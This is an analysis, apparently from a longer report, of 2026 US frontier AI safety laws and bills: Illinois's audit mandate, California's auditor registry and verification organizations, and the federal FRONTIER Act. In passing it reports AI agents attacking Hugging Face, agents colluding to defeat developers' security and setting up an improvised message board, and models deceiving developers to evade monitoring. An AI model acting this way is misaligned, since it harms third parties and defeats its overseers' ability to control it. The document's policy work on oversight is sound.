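In 2026, OpenAI could choose its outside assessors and negotiate what each would examine, because no American law yet required it to have any. The state laws passed by then relied on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. They must also report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires a developer to give anyone access to check what it has published.

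Illinois and California both went further in 2026. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year but has no system for approving auditors. California created such a system but doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

### What Illinois requires of developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an audit, so a start-up with little revenue could train a model of any size without one, even if it had raised billions from investors.

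The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

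From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it stops people stealing its models, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. Internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack came from agents OpenAI was still testing.

Most of the other duties begin a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From then on, a large developer has to:

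- file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and pay a share of the cost of running the law;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

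The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so a developer facing a similar attack could argue that it had nothing to report.

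### Compliance, and a little adequacy

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. The auditor doesn't have to state whether the framework would reduce the risk enough. An auditor could do everything the Act requires without testing a model, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as requiring audits of AI models.

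In the earlier example of the 200 written questions about viruses, an Illinois auditor would have no duty to point out that the limit on correct answers was far too high.

Two provisions bring the audit closer to adequacy. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. An auditor could therefore report that the safety team has no authority to stop a dangerous evaluation. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because this ban is in the section that the auditor checks, an auditor could object if a developer presented a weak test as strong evidence of safety. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

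Developers can also change the framework that auditors check them against. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, a government agency could send the new rules back as too weak. In Illinois, a developer could apparently loosen a limit shortly before a launch, and the next auditor would check whether it had complied with the looser limit.

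### Who picks the auditor, and who reads the report

The Illinois General Assembly let developers choose their own auditors. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the results. No official has to confirm that these conditions are met before the audit begins.

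The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a tie like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would disqualify an Illinois auditor.

Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read these materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict their notes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so a developer might resist both.

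The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer decides what to redact to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

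The Act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand one in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But before suing, he would need a reason to suspect a breach that didn't come from the unredacted report.

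Employees might supply that reason. Developers must not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents who report a serious danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

Only the attorney general can enforce the audit and framework duties. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit, making misleading statements and not following their own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act provides no power to halt a release and no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

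### How California regulates auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-tier system in which registration will be compulsory for auditors, while designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) is voluntary.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor provides its business details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. Registration is closer to a directory listing than to accreditation,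 because the auditor doesn't have to pass a test and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors must follow stricter rules of conduct. They may not audit their own work, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A firm may not assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until their part in the audit is over.

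This cooling-off rule covers moves from developer to auditor, but not the reverse. A developer's former head of biosecurity testing has to wait a year before auditing those tests, but an auditor can join the developer the day after finishing the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months too. Without that wait, an auditor who hopes to work at the developer has a reason not to upset it.

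Under AB 1405, a registered auditor's report must set out the results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the developer, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

The agency can investigate complaints about auditors. It can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the auditor to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's existing rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them that the agency passes on.

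SB 813 sets up the higher tier. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to write, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks and explain its methods, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates if the amount doesn't depend on its findings. Both states thus let developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that Coglianese and Lazer suspected makes certifiers more lenient than government inspectors.

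The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. SB 813 doesn't settle what happens to the past assessments of an IVO that loses its designation, even though developers might still be relying on them.

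Because an IVO's expertise is in assessing risk, it could judge whether a framework is adequate, which the Illinois audit does not do, but someone has to hire it first. IVOs report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to reveal what they found at any developer.

### What an audit is worth in court

A developer might still hire an IVO voluntarily to protect itself against lawsuits. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much this protection shrank. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

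Under the final Act, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A judge or jury can take the audit into account and still find against the developer. This is fairer to people injured by a model that passed a poor audit, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for one. An audit could presumably also help the case against a developer if it listed faults that the developer never fixed, so developers with the most to hide may be the least likely to commission one.

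The protection also depends on someone identifying a standard. As late as July 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission. The agency will instead consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

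### Newsom's executive order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must now publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early. It must finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029 because that date is set by statute.

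The order also told state agencies to consult experts and recommend possible changes to California law by 16 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the four proposals they had to consider:

- Each frontier developer would have an IVO on site to carry out regular audits and evaluations.
- Developers would need independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO considers adequate.
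- Frontier models would have an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch", and an IVO would keep checking that it worked.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would include loss of control of the kind seen in the Hugging Face attack.

The first two proposals would create the duty that California's system lacks. The kill switch might be less useful than it sounds, because somebody has to know when to use it, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the order revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The order doesn't impose any of the four proposals on developers, and the legislature would have to do that.

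### One developer from 2027 to 2029

Tallow, an imaginary developer in San Francisco, has $2 billion in annual revenue, a model above the computing threshold and customers in Illinois. It promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any that scores above a limit.

| From | Illinois | California | What no outsider has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
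| January 2027 | Tallow files a disclosure statement, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | SB 53 already requires a framework and incident reports | Whether Tallow follows its framework |
| January 2028 | Tallow must have a framework and hire an auditor every year | Tallow may hire an IVO, if the agency has designated any | Whether the framework is adequate |
| January 2029 | Annual audits continue | Anyone auditing compliance with California law must register | Whether the framework is adequate |

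In June 2027, Tallow's staff skip half the promised tests to meet a launch date. This breaks SB 53 because Tallow hasn't followed its framework, but no auditor is due to visit. If Tallow's transparency report claims that staff ran every test, the report probably also breaks the Illinois ban on misleading statements. Officials in either state are unlikely to find out unless an employee tells them.

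In 2028 Tallow needs an auditor for Illinois and legally hires a consultancy that California has neither registered nor designated. Tallow has to retain an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see the first report until 2029.

The consultancy confirms that Tallow ran all its tests in 2028. It probably won't mention the tests skipped in 2027, because the Illinois duty to have a framework hadn't yet begun. It also doesn't have to mention that Tallow's limit is too high. An IVO could have warned Tallow about the limit, but Tallow wasn't required to hire one.

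In 2029 the consultancy has to register in California if it also audits Tallow's compliance with California law. Auditing compliance with Illinois law alone apparently doesn't require registration, even if the audit takes place in San Francisco and covers the same framework, because auditors who register have to state only which California laws they cover. In that case, California's independence rules would not apply to the consultancy either.

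Later that year, people harmed by Tallow's model sue in California, and Tallow cites its Illinois audits in its defence. Under SB 813, the audits are relevant only if the consultancy followed a standard identified under that law. By then, the lead auditor has finished the job and gone to work for Tallow, which neither state's new law forbids.

### Cost, duplication and missing standards

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises legislative hearings, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. She expected a registry without clear standards to lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified in favour of the bill, saying that businesses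 wouldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

Ellerveld's comparison holds only if AI auditors have something like accounting standards to check against. In June, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office likened his bill, SB 813, to successful standards for electrical equipment and green buildings, but at that time the bill still included the commission that would have created AI standards.

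Bennett's objection applies even more strongly to Illinois, because auditors there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" starting in 2028, and nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI safety. But an auditor can still check whether staff ran the tests they promised, even if there is no consensus on whether those tests are good. The lack of standards is a better reason to limit what auditors claim than to forgo audits, and the people writing the standards will need some real audits to learn from.

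Cost is a weaker objection, at least for developers. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its law among companies that each have more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies can also afford an auditor. Cost may be a bigger problem for small auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) analysis reported that running an earlier version of California's registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. AB 1405 allows the state to charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If fees had to raise $5 million and 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 a year, which could keep out the non-profits that now do much of the best testing.

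Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The laws are fairly similar so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, so a developer could probably satisfy all three states with one framework.

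Supporters see the overlap as a way to build a national standard while Congress does nothing. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Illinois has barred its cities from adding their own rules for frontier models, and will let developers comply through a federal law if that law has equivalent requirements, including independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws. California's agency must accept existing audits that meet its requirements where practicable. Illinois doesn't have to recognise California's IVOs, so a developer that hired one for its Illinois audit would still have to confirm that it met the Illinois rules.

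Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". Her law still allows this, because it doesn't require developers to hire a registered auditor. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the California bills. The lack of a requirement may help explain their support. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would place a heavier burden on them, since it would require independent evaluations of their models every four months. As of September, Anthropic supported that bill and OpenAI supported a narrower version.

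## The FRONTIER Act: a federal bill with all three layers

Neither Illinois nor California requires anyone to check whether a developer's framework is good enough. A bill in Congress would require such a check for the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines federal minimum requirements for frameworks, an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026.

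The bill grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two released in early June. That draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft had a subtitle on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models and developing standards. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

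### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
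| Large frontier developer | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

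The revenue threshold for a large developer is equivalent to about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in Illinois, so the federal audit requirement would cover many well-funded start-ups that Illinois's would not. But the requirements apply only to developers that meet both conditions. A developer that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would not need a framework or an auditor, and one that spent $30 billion over three years but took in only $4.9 billion would not need an IVO. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested would cover both companies.

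The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is strange for the computing threshold in particular, because as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and some could fall below 10^26 operations. To cover them, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law.

### Minimum requirements and the annual audit

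The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. The requirements must cover nine subjects, including how a developer sets its risk thresholds, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

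These regulations could make the federal law much stronger than the state laws, or hardly stronger at all. The Under Secretary could require developers to measure how much a model helps someone working in a laboratory. A weaker rule might only require developers to describe whatever biological tests they already run, so the 200 written questions about viruses would still be enough to comply.

The bill also leaves unclear whether developers can be fined for frameworks that don't meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks must conform to those requirements. But the fines apply to violations of the section that obliges developers to publish a framework, and that section has its own list of requirements and doesn't refer to the Under Secretary's regulations. A court might read the two parts together, but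 one extra sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

The annual compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model, and the auditor again needs no licence. One difference is that the bill explicitly gives auditors access to staff and systems. It also appears to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of the report, because developers must hand over unredacted versions of anything they publish with redactions. (A separate provision on audits mentions only a redacted copy.)

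Large developers have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The first auditor might therefore start work when the framework is a few days old and there is almost no compliance to examine.

### How an assessor gets and loses a licence

To get a licence, a would-be IVO submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will recommend fixes and check on them, how it will keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the legal standard of safety. The second requirement is demanding, because an IVO can't order a developer to do anything.

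An IVO would have better access than any assessor OpenAI agreed to in November. A very large developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems whenever it reasonably needs them. The IVO assesses models in internal use as well as released ones. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months and disclose any material limits on its access.

Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The developer then publishes a redacted version. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can complain that a redaction is too broad, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to rule on the complaint.

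If an IVO concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO has lost its independence, if its methods are obsolete, or if it has broken its duties under the Act. Unusually, an IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the legal standard, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

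An IVO can therefore protect its licence by reporting faults, which partly offsets the leniency that Coglianese and Lazer would expect of an assessor whose client selects and pays it. However, it might list so many faults that the serious ones are hard to find. The Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs exist.

Other parts of the bill weaken IVOs' incentive to be tough. A very large developer chooses its own IVO, and the bill doesn't stop it from switching to another after a bad report. The bill leaves most rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations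 but sets no fine for it.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability, because a small non-profit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse to assess anyone if it could be held liable for one. But the bill protects careless assessors as fully as careful ones. A cap on damages would have kept small assessors in business while still giving them a financial reason to be careful.

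### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

IVOs must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

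In its simplest form, the test is whether the model's expected benefit, *B*, is greater than its expected harm, *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail only if the probability rose above 5%.

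Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities with much confidence. If an IVO put the probability between 0.5% and 10%, the expected harm would be between $5 billion and $100 billion, and the model could pass or fail depending on which end of the range the IVO favoured.

The test also doesn't require cheap improvements once a model has passed. In this example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, 50 times its cost, but the developer would meet the legal standard without it. A better test would also require any further safeguard that would prevent more harm than it costs.

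A third difficulty is that the bill allows more useful models to be more dangerous. If the expected benefits doubled to $100 billion, the model could carry a 10% chance of the same catastrophe and still be on the borderline. Medical regulators accept riskier drugs for more serious diseases, but the patients who take the risk also stand to gain, whereas the victims of a biological attack might never have used the model. The bill doesn't state whether the developer's own profits count as a benefit, or how to weigh human lives against benefits such as faster software development.

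The bill's drafters had a reason to include benefits. A model that can find flaws in software might help criminals break into hospitals, but it might also help hospitals fix the flaws first. A rule that considered only the first possibility could make everyone less safe. But a rule could count such protective benefits and still set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe that commercial value could not raise.

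The developer does this weighing first, when it sets its risk thresholds and decides what to release. The IVO then judges the result, using methods that it proposed and the Under Secretary approved. The Under Secretary could make IVOs more consistent by requiring them, for example, to report a range of probabilities and the cost of further safeguards. Without such rules, two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about benefits, and IVOs' staff are more likely to be experts in risk than in benefits.

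### When the assessor and the developer disagree

After an IVO recommends a fix, the two sides have a short exchange:

- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
- Within seven days of that, the IVO signs an opinion on whether the response is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the IVO's opinion.

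The bill doesn't require the developer to carry out the fix. The developer can face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access or not filing its reports, but not simply for leaving the risk at an unacceptable level.

Suppose Tallow, the developer from the earlier example, has grown very large. Its IVO finds that the limit on its biological test is far too high. Tallow replies that it will review the limit next year, and the IVO calls this response inadequate. Tallow forwards the IVO's opinion on time and releases its model the next day, apparently without breaking any rule in this part of the bill.

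The public might not learn that the IVO objected to Tallow's response. Tallow must publish a redacted copy of the assessment report, but the IVO writes its opinion on the response later, and the bill requires Tallow to send that opinion only to the Under Secretary.

The Under Secretary could order another assessment to see whether Tallow had made the fix. A stronger option would be for the minimum requirements to make every developer promise in its framework to follow its IVO's recommendations. If Tallow then ignored a recommendation, it would violate its own framework, and the annual auditor would have to report the violation. It would be simpler for Congress to require developers to make the recommended fix or appeal to the Under Secretary, and to publish the IVO's opinion either way.

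### Incidents and emergency orders

Frontier developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents within the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as in Illinois. The 24-hour reports would go to law enforcement.

The federal definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, while Illinois counts it only if it causes death or injury. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore very probably count. It's less clear whether the agents' improvised message board in May would have counted, because the bill doesn't define loss of control. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

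The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
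2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. A court could review a final order but could not normally intervene while the order was still provisional.

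The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably presents a risk now, even if nobody is trying to make one. A Secretary who read the definition this way could stop a great many models, while another might wait for evidence of an actual plot. Congress should probably specify which reading it intends before granting the power.

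This part of the bill would also benefit developers. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Under the bill, the government would have to give its reasons in writing and eventually defend them in court.

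### Does the override of state law expire?

The most contested part of the bill is preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. They could still enforce general laws, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

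Some accounts give this preemption a three-year limit. For example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, criticised a three-year provision in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act". The limit comes from the June draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against it that month (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

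The bill introduced in the U.S. House in July has no such limit. Preemption would begin when the bill became law and last until Congress changed it. Fiefia's complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" therefore applies more strongly to the July bill than to the draft.

Exactly which state laws the bill would preempt is less clear. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois as targets, but a state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acted were not "new". California's new rules for auditors would apparently survive because they bind auditors, not developers. Lawsuits under general state law, such as Bonta's case against OpenAI, would apparently survive too. A Massachusetts requirement for evaluations every four months would almost certainly be preempted.

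### Is there anyone to do the work?

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for outside checks on frontier AI. It argues that models are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, and it wants a competitive market of verifiers to narrow this gap. Competition could encourage IVOs to develop better tests but also to be more lenient with clients, so the results depend heavily on how strictly the Under Secretary licenses them.

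ARI, in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects to the override of state safeguards. Its objection is stronger when one compares the deadlines in the bill. Suppose the July text became law on 1 July 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | States lose the power to impose new obligations on developers in the three areas |
| 28 December 2027 | The Under Secretary's rules on frameworks and IVO licences are due |
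| 1 July 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and an auditor |
| No deadline | The Under Secretary licenses the first IVO |
| One year after that licence | Very large developers must have an IVO |

If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO in July 2028, very large developers would need one by July 2029, and the first assessment might not arrive until about the end of 2029. If no suitable IVO applied, the requirement would never take effect. Meanwhile, Illinois could have lost the audits that its own law requires from January 2028.

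The usual reply is that developers need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the December panel that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. That argument matters less for this bill than for AI law in general, because the bill mainly covers companies that can afford a $1 billion research programme. One framework would probably satisfy the existing state laws anyway. Even if a single standard is desirable, Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

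In the new office's first 180 days, the Under Secretary would also have to complete three sets of regulations, with public comment on each, and set up two confidential reporting systems. The bill provides no dedicated budget or special hiring powers for this work. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. An office that starts late and can't pay for AI experts would struggle to tell a good IVO from a bad one, and the rest of the scheme depends on that judgement.

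ARI also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because members of the public, including employees, could report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary. But the bill doesn't protect employees from losing their jobs for doing so. The June draft did, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls those protections the best part of it. Restoring them would be a simple improvement, and a timely one after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

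### ARI's alternative: government first

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes using government examiners from the start and adding private ones later, if enough good ones exist. The proposal covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government standards would cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control.

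ARI distinguishes between compliance and adequacy in the same way as the FRONTIER Act, but draws the opposite conclusion about who should judge adequacy. It regards this as a decision about public policy and would never delegate it. Private assessors could help only with compliance, in three phases:

- At first, the government examines every developer itself. Part of its staff would work like the teams that the Federal Reserve assigns permanently to the largest banks.
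- Once the government certifies that there are enough qualified IVOs for a particular risk, each developer also hires one of them. Government examiners and the IVO both examine the developer.
- In a mature market, two IVOs examine each developer. The developer picks one and the government assigns the other, while government examiners continue to do a share of the work.

If two examinations differed markedly, the government would investigate why. This is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer needs only one IVO at a time and nobody routinely repeats that IVO's work. Comparing examinations would not help much if both examiners used the same tests, for the reasons given in the first section.

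| | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges adequacy | An IVO that the developer chooses | The government |
| How IVOs get paid | Rules to come from the Under Secretary | Developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs |
| Lawsuits against IVOs | Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Some protection at first, which shrinks as IVOs take over more of the work |
| Emergency orders | Up to 45 days before a final order that a court can review | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for longer |
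| State laws | States can't add obligations in the three areas | States can set stricter rules |
| Expiry | None | After nine years, unless Congress renews it |

ARI would also limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer and require developers to change IVOs from time to time. These rules address an IVO's incentive to please its clients more directly than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

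The main weakness of ARI's plan is that it needs many government experts immediately. ARI expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of skill. American meat inspection had the opposite problem, with plenty of inspectors but too little expertise. ARI calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. Without them, its plan would probably be worse than the FRONTIER Act, because at first there would be no licensed private assessors to make up for examiners who lacked expertise.

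Both plans therefore need a capable public office, and the FRONTIER Act would be safer if it adopted ARI's rule that the government must always carry out some examinations itself. The Under Secretary could then check IVOs' work and identify the bad IVOs before a disaster happened.

### The bill in December 2026

H.R. 9925 has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and records no further action by early September. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would amend and vote on the bill that month.

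On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November. This change would remove the strongest objection to the July bill, although someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective. An Illinois audit is stricter than no federal audit, but it's harder to tell whether it is stricter than an assessment by an IVO.

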